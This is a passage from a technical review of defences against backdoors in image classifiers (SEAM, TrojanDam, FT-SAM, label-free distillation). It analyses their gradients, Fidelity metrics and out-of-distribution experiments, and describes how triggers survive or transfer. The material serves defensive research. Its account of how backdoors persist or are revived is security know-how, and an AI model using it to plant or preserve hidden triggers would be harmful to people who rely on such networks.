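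Updating only selected convolution kernels (the small filters that a network slides across an image) also raised the number of large gradients. With 300 OOD images, updating kernels that made up 15% of the parameters produced over 80,000 large gradients, about twice as many as training the whole network or the same share of individually chosen weights. It overtook both alternatives within eight rounds.

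### Did the redundant weights become active?

Dai and colleagues conclude that the mixture activated redundant neurons by tying them to the OOD images. What they measured, though, was the gradient of the loss on main-task images, which can grow for other reasons. In the notation of the linear theory, with $r_k(x)$ for the residual on class $k$ and $\phi_k(x)$ for the gradient of that class's score, the gradient of the loss is

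$$\nabla_w L(x) = -\sum_k r_k(x)\,\phi_k(x).$$

A weight's entry in $\phi_k$ should change if the weight acquires a new role in the network, but it can also change because the network has become less sure of its answers on CIFAR-10. Lower confidence produces larger residuals, which enlarge the gradients of all the weights at once. For example, if the probability of the correct class drops from 99% to 90%, the residual on that class grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and a gradient of 0.007 can become 0.07 without any change in how the network uses the weight.

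Random labels could well have this effect. In the federated version of the defence, main-task accuracy fell from 89.02% to 86.67% as the server increased its mislabelled images from 200 to 800. Dai and colleagues do not report the main-task loss of the three centralised networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference in gradients it accounts for.

The design of the comparison also favours the mixture. The network trained only on CIFAR-10 had been minimising the same loss whose gradients Dai and colleagues then measured, so small gradients were to be expected. The mixed network had been minimising the sum of two losses. Wherever such training settles, the two gradients cancel,

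$$\nabla L_{\text{main}} \approx -\nabla L_{\text{OOD}},$$

and neither has to be small. A large main-task gradient then means that the OOD images are holding a weight away from where the main task would put it.

The network trained only on OOD images contradicts the simplest version of this objection, that high loss alone produces large gradients. It had no CIFAR-10 images to learn from, so its main-task loss should have been high, yet its gradients were small. But these small gradients can also be explained without redundant weights. A network trained on constantly changing random labels tends to give all ten classes a probability of about 10%, whatever the image. Over a balanced set of images, the residuals for each class then average to zero. If the network also responds to all images in much the same way, their gradients largely cancel in the average. The result therefore shows that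 gradient size depends on more than the loss, but not that the mixture recruited redundant weights.

The size of the main-task gradients may matter more to the defence than what causes it. Honest clients train on main-task data, so a large main-task gradient on a weight means that their updates will change that weight, which is the interference TrojanDam needs. But these changes would tend to undo the OOD training, and only an experiment with an attacker can show whether they also counteract a backdoor. The centralised experiment included no attack. It also counted the gradients near zero without identifying the weights they belonged to. If all gradients had grown tenfold, that count would also have fallen, but the weights that mattered least to the main task would still matter least.

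A control matched for loss would separate the two explanations. The experimenter would save copies of the CIFAR-10-only network during training, then compare the gradients of the mixed network with those of the copy that has the same main-task loss. If the gradients were similar, the higher loss would be a sufficient explanation. If the mixed network still had many more large gradients, particularly in weights with near-zero gradients in the matched copy, the case for activation would be much stronger. Both networks would have to start from the same initial weights so that individual weights could be compared between them. A more direct check is to measure $\phi_k$, the gradient of the class scores, because it does not include the residual.

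Neither check would show that the images have to be OOD, because the mixture introduced unfamiliar images and random labels together. Testing this would require training two more networks, one with random labels on some of the CIFAR-10 images and one with stable, non-random labels on the CIFAR-100 images.

### Which layers change when SEAM scrambles the labels

Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured activations instead of gradients. They took a backdoored VGG-16 at three points (before SEAM, after forgetting and after recovery), gave it the same clean images each time, and compared each layer with its earlier self using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the layer's activations at two of these points, with one row per image, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. In its simplest form, the measure is

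$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the layer arranges the images in the same way at both points, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Neurons can swap roles without lowering the score, so a value of 1 does not mean that the weights are unchanged.

After the forgetting step, the early layers still closely resembled those of the original network, and the difference grew towards the output. Zhu, Tang and colleagues argue that SEAM is fast because the early layers keep their learned features, so retraining mainly has to repair the last few layers. The measurement also shows one way SEAM departs from the linear theory, which holds $\phi$ fixed. A weight's gradient depends on the activations that feed into it, so if the late layers' activations change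 a lot, $\phi$ must change too.

The paper infers that SEAM breaks the chain from trigger to target class in the late layers and leaves the earlier part intact. This is plausible, but the comparison used only clean images. A layer's response to clean images could stay the same while its response to a trigger changes, or the reverse.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues revived the dormant backdoor, but this is only weak evidence that traces of the trigger survived. They needed triggered images to make up more than 4% of the later fine-tuning set, and that proportion might also be enough to plant a new backdoor in a clean network. Fine-tuning a clean network on the same data would show how much of the revival was relearning.

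### How fine-tuning treats the backdoor's neurons

Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images changes much less. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) examined the experiment with a blended backdoor where attack success stayed at 82.22%. They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change and measured the gradients on the first batch of 256 images. The gradients were all small, and about the same size for the neurons that responded most and least to the trigger. Fine-tuning therefore did not tend to change the backdoor neurons more than the others. After fine-tuning, the network's internal representations of triggered images still formed a separate cluster.

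Their alternative, FT-SAM, uses the same clean images with the same correct labels, but computes the gradient somewhere else. Before each step it shifts the weights temporarily in a direction that raises the clean loss, by

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T^2\,\nabla L(w)}{\|T\,\nabla L(w)\|},$$

where $T$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values and $\rho$ limits the size of the shift. It then calculates the gradient at $w+\epsilon$ and applies it to the original weights $w$. Because of $T$, larger weights shift further. Zhu, Wei and colleagues chose this scaling because they had found that neurons with large weights tended to be the ones that responded most to the trigger.

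With FT-SAM, gradients were larger for neurons with a higher trigger-activated change, and neurons with large weights changed most. Attack success for the blended backdoor fell to 4.91%. Across ten attacks, average attack success was 2.47% with FT-SAM and 38.81% with ordinary fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy with FT-SAM was 92.10%.

A defence can evidently change the backdoor's neurons without OOD images or random labels. It may be enough to compute gradients where the network makes mistakes. The BAN experiments suggest that this works because, if shifting the weights to raise the clean loss makes a backdoored network classify clean images as the target class, correcting those mistakes also trains against the backdoor. Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning fails because clean images do not activate the backdoor, so they add noise to the weights during fine-tuning. A higher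 loss could therefore be part of how a defence works as well as a confounding factor in the TrojanDam measurement. The FT-SAM study provides stronger evidence because it shows which neurons received the larger gradients.

Wei and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning stopped too soon, call the area of weight space where both the clean loss and the backdoor loss are low the "backdoor region". To explain why moving further along the same line helps, they assume that the initial weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ minimise the backdoor loss. If $d$ is the total weight change from fine-tuning and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, then moving $t$ times as far gives

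$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{init}}+t\,d)-L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{init}})\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\,d^\top H\,d .$$

At a minimum of the backdoor loss, the right-hand side cannot be negative. In directions where the loss curves upwards, it grows with the square of the distance, so moving the weights further weakens the backdoor. If the loss is flat in some direction, the right-hand side is zero and the weights can move a long way without weakening the backdoor.

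The defence Distance-Driven Detoxification moves selected weights as far as possible from their initial values while penalising any loss on clean data above a set limit. It usually selects one or a few layers, such as the final ones, to avoid overfitting the small clean dataset, and it constrains the size of the weights so that rescaling them does not count as distance. SEAM's changes were also greatest near the output, but this was a by-product of its random labels.

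The two fine-tuning studies got different results for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 98.90% to 1.26%. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, WaNet was one of the attacks for which the backdoor loss stayed low, even though they used the same type of network and all the clean images available to them. Whether fine-tuning moves a network out of the backdoor region probably depends on settings such as the learning rate as well as on the attack.

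### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures trigger-activated change before and after training on OOD images or random labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used it to rank neurons, and Iwahana and colleagues used it to check their estimates. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) come closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They found that after six other defences, the backdoor-related neurons often still responded to triggered images much as they had before the defence, even where attack success was close to zero.

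The same could be true of SEAM, and its published layer comparison would not reveal it. Measuring trigger-activated change in every layer before forgetting, after forgetting and after recovery would show whether the neurons stop responding to the trigger or the output layer stops using their response. TrojanDam starts before there is a backdoor to measure, so a researcher would have to run the same attack on a protected and an unprotected network and compare how strongly the neurons in each respond to the trigger.

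## Experiments that scramble labels and then retrain image classifiers

The case for SEAM rests more on its experiments than on its theory. Zhu, Tang and colleagues reported the experiments in 2022 and presented them at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so they predate FT-SAM, BAN and most of the other defences discussed above.

### Three datasets and two attacks

The main experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and CIFAR-10. On each dataset, Zhu, Tang and colleagues trained four standard networks (ShuffleNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101). They planted backdoors using the reflection attack, which needs only poisoned training data, and TrojanNet, which requires control of the network. In TrojanNet, the attacker trains a small separate network to recognise a 4×4 pattern of black and white pixels, then merges it with the victim's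 network near the output. Each attack had one randomly chosen source class, and attack success was the share of triggered images from that class that the network assigned to the target class.

SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. On GTSRB, 0.1% is 39 images, fewer than one per class, so the forgetting step evidently does not need images from every class.

Before SEAM, every backdoor worked on at least 99.68% of triggered images. Afterwards, attack success rates were at most 2.22% for the reflection attack and 3.67% for TrojanNet. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.44 percentage points. The TrojanNet result is more surprising because the part that recognises the trigger began as a separate network. A possible explanation is that the two networks share their last layer, and SEAM changes the late layers most.

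### Fidelity

To express both results in one number, Zhu, Tang and colleagues define Fidelity as

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy after}-\text{attack success after}}{\text{clean accuracy before}},$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the defence. For the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with TrojanNet, clean accuracy went from 95.11% to 94.25% and attack success ended at 3.67%, so Fidelity was

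$$\frac{94.25-3.67}{95.11}=95.24\%.$$

This was the lowest of the 24 results in the main experiments. The highest was 99.63%.

A network that keeps all its accuracy and loses its backdoor completely has a Fidelity of 100%, or slightly more if retraining improves its accuracy. An untreated backdoored network scores just below zero. The measure's weakness is that it counts a point of lost accuracy the same as a point of remaining attack success, although the difference would matter greatly to a bank that uses the network to recognise faces. If a network starts with 90% accuracy, a Fidelity of 90% could mean that its accuracy fell to 81% and the backdoor is gone, or that its accuracy is intact and the backdoor still works on 9% of triggered images.

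### Thousands of networks and very few images

Zhu, Tang and colleagues also used networks from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition founded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Rounds 3 and 4 each contain 1,584 image classifiers. Round 3 triggers are coloured polygons or Instagram-style filters. Round 4 triggers are subtler, and some work only at a certain position relative to the object in the picture.

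The organisers supplied only a few clean images per class for each network, about 0.1% of its training data, and SEAM had to use these for both forgetting and recovery. Average Fidelity over the infected networks was 89.84% in round 3 and 88.75% in round 4 according to the paper's results table, but 89.85% and 86.75% according to its text. The process took 39 seconds per network.

These are good results for so little data, but the averages are hard to interpret. The networks started with an accuracy of around 90%, so a Fidelity of 88.75% means that the lost accuracy and the remaining attack success rate added up to about ten percentage points. The average would be almost the same whether SEAM left a small weakness in every network or cleaned nine out of ten perfectly and failed completely on the tenth.

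### Comparison with three other defences

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, and the defender then trains the network on images that carry the pattern and have correct labels. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network and uses it as a teacher for the original.

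The table gives the Fidelity of SEAM and the first two of these defences. The ranges cover the four networks, and the TrojAI figures are averages. All three defences had the same amount of clean data.

| Dataset and attack | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reflection | below 0 to 72.75% | 87.95–90.89% | 96.90–98.64% |
| MNIST, TrojanNet | 89.61–100% | 89.13–100.97% | 97.55–99.63% |
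| GTSRB, reflection | 96.36–99.04% | 99.48–100.25% | 96.71–98.75% |
| GTSRB, TrojanNet | 99.41–99.97% | 86.35–97.28% | 97.07–97.99% |
| CIFAR-10, reflection | 57.17–90.79% | 82.03–92.25% | 96.65–98.04% |
| CIFAR-10, TrojanNet | 89.23–89.67% | 86.95–97.19% | 95.24–96.17% |
| TrojAI, round 3 | 53.42% | 71.33% | 89.84% |
| TrojAI, round 4 | 54.15% | 72.81% | 88.75% |

SEAM is the most consistent of the three, but on GTSRB, Fine-Pruning beat it on all four networks against the reflection attack, and Neural Cleanse beat it on all four against TrojanNet. Neural Cleanse did worst against reflections on MNIST, probably because it looks for small patterns and a reflection can cover the whole image. SEAM's advantage is largest on TrojAI, where clean data are scarcest.

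The comparison with NAD shows the same dependence on data. For a ResNet-18 with a TrojanNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, Fidelity was:

| Clean data, as a share of training data | NAD | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.24% | 96.21% |
| 1% | 56.35% | 89.04% |
| 0.1% | 18.61% | 85.04% |

SEAM was also faster than Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 containing a reflection backdoor, SEAM took 686 seconds, Neural Cleanse 1,662 and Fine-Pruning 1,293. Across all the networks trained on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, SEAM's published times add up to about a fifth of Neural Cleanse's total and two-fifths of Fine-Pruning's. The paper states one-sixth and one-quarter, which would be a larger advantage. The gap was much wider on TrojAI. In round 3, SEAM took 39 seconds per network, Neural Cleanse 5,218 and Fine-Pruning 2,107. SEAM's advantage comes partly from the settings, because Fine-Pruning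 ran for 300 passes through the clean data on the three standard datasets and 1,000 on TrojAI, whereas SEAM stops as soon as accuracy has recovered. The paper gives no running times for NAD.

### How strong were the competing defences?

Other researchers' results for the same three defences vary so much that SEAM's lead over them is hard to generalise. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested all three against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 clean images. Their averages convert to a Fidelity of about 85% for NAD, 68% for Neural Cleanse and 18% for Fine-Pruning. NAD did slightly better than in the SEAM comparison, with less than half the data, while Fine-Pruning did far worse.

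Fine-Pruning's results against a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10 vary even more. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered attack success from 94.43% to 12.39% on a VGG-19. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which used a ResNet-18, attack success fell from 100% to 71.71%. In Xie and colleagues' test it stayed at 100%, probably because they pruned neurons in one layer until accuracy had dropped by ten points and, going by their description, did no fine-tuning afterwards. In the SEAM comparison, Fine-Pruning could remove up to 82% of all neurons, and lengthy fine-tuning followed.

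### Is it the wrong labels that remove the backdoor?

SEAM's second step, retraining on clean images with correct labels, was much less effective without the scrambling step before it. Zhu, Tang and colleagues compared SEAM with what they call continuous training, in which the defender keeps training the backdoored network on clean data without scrambling it first. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, continuous training gave a Fidelity of 40.11%, against 96.21% for SEAM.

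Another comparison addresses the opposite suspicion, that SEAM wipes the network and the defender simply trains a new one. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data reached an accuracy of 71.79%, while one that had gone through SEAM reached 91.43%. On GTSRB the figures were 72.12% and 97.16%. The scrambled network must have kept much of what it had learned. (The MNIST figure for training from scratch, 31.25%, is so low for 6,000 images of digits that something probably went wrong in training.)

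However, both steps are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on correctly labelled images with a high initial learning rate of 0.1. Clean accuracy fell to almost zero in the first pass or two and then rose again, and they found that fine-tuning suppressed backdoors best in this regime. The networks forgot and recovered much as they do under SEAM, but without any wrong labels. Accuracy recovered only to about 80% with 2,000 images and about 60% with 1,000. Random labels may therefore be valuable mainly because they disrupt the backdoor while doing less damage to accuracy on the main task. Testing this would require running SEAM and high-rate fine-tuning on the same networks with the same images.

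Training on wrong labels at a low learning rate can reduce a network's clean accuracy while leaving its backdoor intact, the reverse of what SEAM needs. BaDExpert trains a copy of the suspect network on mislabelled clean images for one pass at a learning rate of 0.0001. Across the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy by about 50 percentage points but hardly changed attack success. Xie and colleagues use the resulting network to recognise triggered inputs. When they raised the learning rate to 0.001, accuracy and attack success both fell to about zero, as in SEAM.

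Xie and colleagues suggest that their observation differs from that of Zhu, Tang and colleagues because of the learning rate. This is convincing, since they produced both outcomes by changing only that setting. The choice of wrong labels mattered little, as the backdoor survived whether they shifted each label to the next class, drew the labels at random, or spread them evenly over the wrong classes.

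This matters for SEAM because its forgetting step stops when clean accuracy falls below a threshold, and the defender cannot measure attack success. In the low-rate experiments, accuracy was still around 40%, so SEAM would have kept training under its rule for ten classes. But the results show that a large loss of clean accuracy does not guarantee that the backdoor has weakened at all. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports that unlearning chosen clean images can strengthen a planted backdoor, so an attacker may even be able to exploit forgetting.

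### The cost to a clean network

A defender who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor will also apply SEAM to clean ones. Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy fell from 94.63% to 93.14% for ShuffleNet, from 95.12% to 94.42% for VGG-16, from 93.09% to 92.18% for ResNet-18 and from 96.98% to 95.73% for ResNet-101, an average loss of about 1.1 percentage points. The ResNet-18 figure is doubtful because, in the main results, 93.09% is the accuracy of the network with a reflection backdoor, and the clean network has 96.50%.

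With the same share of data, SEAM achieved a Fidelity of 85.04% on the ResNet-18 with a TrojanNet backdoor. If that network also lost only one point of accuracy, its backdoor must still have worked on about 13% of triggered images, and if the backdoor was gone, the network must have lost over 14 points. SEAM therefore removes the backdoor almost completely with little loss of accuracy only when the defender has more clean data.

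### Ordinary images in both steps

Both steps of SEAM use in-distribution images. Zhu, Tang and colleagues explicitly assume that the clean data used for recovery has the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use.

The experiments therefore provide no evidence that OOD images would work as well. Nobody appears to have published a version of SEAM that replaces the forgetting set with OOD images and leaves everything else unchanged, although the experiment would take little effort. It would need two small changes. OOD images don't belong to any of the network's classes, so the defender would have to decide what counts as a wrong label, perhaps any class except the one the network predicts. Accuracy on OOD images is also undefined, so the defender would still need some ordinary images to decide when to stop.

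Using OOD images instead of ordinary ones for forgetting would save the defender very few ordinary images, even if it worked. In the main experiments, the forgetting set is a hundredth of the size of the recovery set, and recovery requires ordinary images. The linear theory provides a better reason to try OOD images, which is that recovery on ordinary images might then undo less of the forgetting.

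### SEAM in other researchers' hands

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) tested SEAM on detecting botnets (groups of hijacked computers) from records of network traffic. A recovery set of 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%. On images, SEAM had reached a Fidelity of at least 89% with a 1% recovery set.

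Several differences could explain the gap. The attack leaves the labels of its poisoned examples correct, and traffic records may not give a network the reusable early features that help SEAM recover on photographs. The number of classes may also matter. If the task is only to separate botnet traffic from normal traffic, each example has just one possible wrong label, so the labels are no longer random and the network learns the original task in reverse instead of becoming uncertain. SEAM's forgetting threshold of 60% accuracy for two classes is also lenient. The rerun does not contradict the image results, but it shows that they don't automatically apply to other kinds of data.

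Recent comparisons on images mostly leave out SEAM. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) lists it among 183 papers on backdoor defences but does not test it. Iwahana and colleagues did not include SEAM among the eight methods they compared with their own, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* does not test it either. The high Fidelity figures reported in 2022 therefore still lack an independent check on the datasets used to obtain them.

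Later results for related methods are mixed. Abad and colleagues ran BaDExpert with its default settings on CIFAR-100, and average attack success ranged from 66.8% to 98.7%, depending on how much of the training data was poisoned. Its inventors had reported an average of 5.1% on CIFAR-10. BaDExpert depends on finding a learning rate that damages the main task but spares the backdoor, and the default rate was chosen for other networks and data. NAD did better in the same study, with attack success of around 25% on CIFAR-100, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

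Newer defences also make the network forget and then relearn, but use this process to locate the backdoor. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) replaces random labels with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on correctly labelled images. The ascent continues until clean accuracy falls below a set level, and the defence uses this unlearning phase to identify suspicious neurons. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also unlearns and recovers, and removes the neurons that recover abnormally.

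*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports an attack that Reconstructive Neuron Pruning failed to stop on CIFAR-10. The defence found almost no neurons to remove at any setting, and attack success stayed at 100%, although the defence neutralised every other attack tested. SEAM might avoid this failure because it changes the network without having to identify the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

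## Experiments that distil a clean network from unlabelled images

SEAM's recovery step needs clean images with correct labels. The distillation defence of Pang and colleagues uses unlabelled images instead. The suspect network already classifies ordinary images well, so it can act as the teacher. A student network learns to imitate its outputs and replaces it after training.

### A partly reset copy

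The student starts as a copy of the teacher. In each layer, the defender then picks some of the weights at random and gives them new random values. If $W_l^t$ holds the teacher's weights in layer $l$ and $R_l$ the new values, the student starts with

$$W_l^s = (1-m_l)\odot W_l^t + m_l\odot R_l ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $m_l$ is a mask of zeros and ones. The share of ones in the mask, $\delta_l$, sets how much of the layer loses its training.

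For a ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues set $\delta_l$ to 1% in the first convolutional layer and the first two of the network's eight blocks, 3% in the next two, 9% in the two after that, 27% in the last two and 10% in the output layer. This resets about a fifth of all the weights. Over 90% of the reset weights are in the last two blocks, which are by far the largest.

They chose rising shares after plotting how the network grouped clean and triggered images. Resetting an early layer mixed up the clean classes, while resetting a late one mostly kept them apart and partly broke up the cluster of triggered images. They note that the layers containing a backdoor depend on the architecture and dataset, so these shares may not suit other networks.

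The student then trains on the defender's images for 100 passes, while the teacher stays fixed. Both networks turn their class scores $z_k$ into probabilities

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

and the student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

$$L=\sum_k p_k^t\,\log\frac{p_k^t}{p_k^s},$$

which is zero when the two outputs agree. The temperature $T$ controls how much the smaller probabilities count. With invented scores of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1% at $T=1$, but 47%, 36% and 17% at $T=4$.

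The gradient with respect to the student's score for class $k$ is $(p_k^s-p_k^t)/T$, so the residual is now the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the student were an exact copy of the teacher, the residual would be zero on every image, and training would not change the student or remove its backdoor. The reset makes the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, so the residual is no longer zero and training can update the student.

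### What the teacher's outputs should carry

The loss compares the two networks only on the defender's images. If none of these contains the trigger, the teacher's outputs never reflect the backdoor, so the loss does not train the student to restore the parts of the backdoor that the reset damaged.

A student can learn the main task from images outside it because the teacher outputs a probability for each class. CIFAR-10 has no fox class, but the teacher might give a photograph of a fox a 60% probability of being a dog, 30% a cat and 5% a deer. These probabilities reflect how the teacher weighs dog-like features against cat-like ones. A student that matches thousands of such outputs has to place its class boundaries roughly where the teacher does.

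The argument holds only if the teacher's outputs on trigger-free images contain no trace of the backdoor and the weights that were not reset do not preserve it.

### Comparison with six defences that use labels

Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with six attacks: a patch attack, a blended attack that mixes in random noise, a label-consistent attack, SIG (which adds a faint wave pattern), WaNet (which warps the image) and an input-aware attack whose trigger differs from image to image. They trained 14 backdoored networks per attack on each dataset, varying the target class and the random seed.

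Every defence received 2,500 clean images, and all except the distillation method also received the labels. Three of the six competitors have not been described yet. Mode Connectivity Repair looks for better weights along a curve between the backdoored network and a fine-tuned copy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes the neurons that are most sensitive to disturbance. I-BAU searches for image changes that fool the network and trains it to resist them. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

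| Defence | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.18% | 92.74% | 97.48% | 97.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% | 91.98% | 54.87% | 99.81% |
| Fine-Pruning | 22.55% | 92.25% | 51.82% | 99.72% |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | 3.04% | 87.69% | 27.19% | 99.68% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.56% | 90.14% | 16.29% | 95.84% |
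| NAD | 11.26% | 91.82% | 31.83% | 99.83% |
| I-BAU | 10.47% | 91.19% | 5.27% | 99.75% |
| Distillation without labels | 3.74% | 91.59% | 0.54% | 97.05% |

On CIFAR-10, the two defences that removed more of the backdoor than distillation also reduced accuracy more. On GTSRB, distillation had the lowest attack success by a wide margin, but five of the defences that use labelled data raised clean accuracy by almost two points, because true labels, unlike the suspect network's own outputs, can correct that network's mistakes.

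Labels mattered less on ten classes of ImageNet, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average success rate of four attacks to 1.7% and distillation reduced it to 2.4%.

### Distilling on outside images

For the OOD tests, Pang and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 networks and changed the images used for distillation. They took 2,500 images each from GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, and built a third set, Tiny-ImageNet++, from 20,000 small photographs spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The figures are attack success rates, except in the last row.

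| Attack | CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| Input-aware | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| Label-consistent | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| SIG | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Average | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
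| Average clean accuracy | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

Accuracy on the main task drops little with the two photographic sets but falls nine points with the traffic signs of GTSRB. However, ImageNet includes many breeds of dog and several kinds of truck, and CIFAR-10 has dog and truck classes, so the photographic sets differ from CIFAR-10 more in source than in subject. The GTSRB column is better evidence of how well unrelated images work.

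*Removing Backdoor Behaviors with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version, describes the results with OOD data alone as comparable to those of the labelled defences. That is fair for the averages, but the attack that survives best depends on the source of the images. Traffic signs removed the blended attack but left WaNet almost intact, and Tiny-ImageNet did the opposite, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which set to use.

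Using more varied images seems to help, since with the total fixed at 2,000 images, attack success tended to fall as the number of ImageNet classes rose, while accuracy barely changed. Using more images is less reliable. Adding images from Tiny-ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ raised attack success for the blended attack, SIG and WaNet. Pang and colleagues suggest that some internet photographs contain light noise resembling these triggers. This can't fully explain the WaNet result, because WaNet's success rate also rose, from 9.86% to 16.67%, when they doubled the number of CIFAR-10 images.

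They also tested whether the graded outputs matter by training students on only the teacher's top class for each image. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.09 points with CIFAR-10 images and by 2.29 with Tiny-ImageNet. Graded outputs therefore help more with OOD images, as the argument implies, but the student reached 88.77% without them.

### How much the layer-wise rule adds

An ablation on CIFAR-10 images compared three ways of distributing the reset, each covering about a fifth of the weights:

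| Share reset per layer | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every layer | 3.87% | 91.39% |
| Falling towards the output | 2.11% | 86.30% |
| Rising towards the output | 3.74% | 91.59% |

Heavily resetting the early layers removed slightly more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by over five points, presumably because the student could not relearn basic visual features from 2,500 images. The rising shares hardly beat a uniform reset, so most of the benefit comes from resetting some weights and distilling, regardless of the exact schedule. The ablation did not include OOD images, which give the student less to relearn from, so the schedule might matter more with them.

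### When the teacher reveals the backdoor without a trigger

The strongest evidence against the first assumption comes from Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*. They distilled backdoored CIFAR-10 networks into narrower students, which could not reuse any of the original networks' weights. One set of students learned from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and another from patches of a single large picture that did not contain the trigger.

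For a patch attack, the attack success rate was 4.3% in the student trained on CIFAR-10 images and 99.6% in the one trained on the picture patches. For a trigger spread over the whole image, the rates were 11.1% and 100%. The backdoor can only have reached these students through the teacher's outputs. The students trained on the picture patches also had higher clean accuracy (for the patch attack, 79.8% against 74.6%), so the picture patches transferred more of the teacher's normal classification ability as well as its backdoor.

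Hong and colleagues attribute the backdoor's transfer to the teacher's graded outputs. For example, a patch of brickwork that slightly resembles the trigger might raise the teacher's probability for "truck" from 10% to 40% (illustrative numbers). The student learns to associate this texture with "truck", and a real trigger may then be enough to make it predict "truck". Hong and colleagues add that cropping and distorting ordinary pictures can easily produce patterns close to random-looking triggers by accident.

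However, a backdoor seems able to survive distillation without graded outputs. In the Tiny-ImageNet tests of Pang and colleagues, the blended attack still worked on 69.48% of triggered images when the student was trained using only the teacher's top class.

A heavily poisoned teacher may also pass its backdoor to the student through ordinary images. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training set with a patch attack, distillation on CIFAR-10 images left attack success at 19.3%, while NAD reduced it to 1.6%. Pang and colleagues think so much poison biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student inherits this bias.

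The two groups' results for patch attacks differ widely, at 4.47% on Tiny-ImageNet and 99.6% on the picture patches. The variety of the images is a likely reason, since more classes reduced attack success. But the students also differed in architecture, starting weights and training length (100 passes against 500). Distilling a fresh student on Tiny-ImageNet would show how much the images matter.

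Hong and colleagues propose a remedy that shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers. A backdoor relies on few channels, so an image that keeps its predicted class after the shuffle is suspicious and gets less weight in the loss. If the user can't find a suitable shuffle or wants more protection, the student instead trains to ignore the single pattern that changes its outputs most. For the students trained on picture patches, this defence reduced attack success to 14.5% and 21.8%, but in the second case clean accuracy also fell by 20 points.

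### When the student's own weights keep it

About four-fifths of the weights in Pang and colleagues' student come from the backdoored network. The low attack success with CIFAR-10 images suggests that distillation usually disrupts what remains of the backdoor. The failures with OOD images are harder to interpret, because either the student learned the backdoor from the teacher's outputs or training on those images did not sufficiently disrupt the backdoor it had kept. Measuring attack success immediately after the reset would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper provides only plots for that stage.

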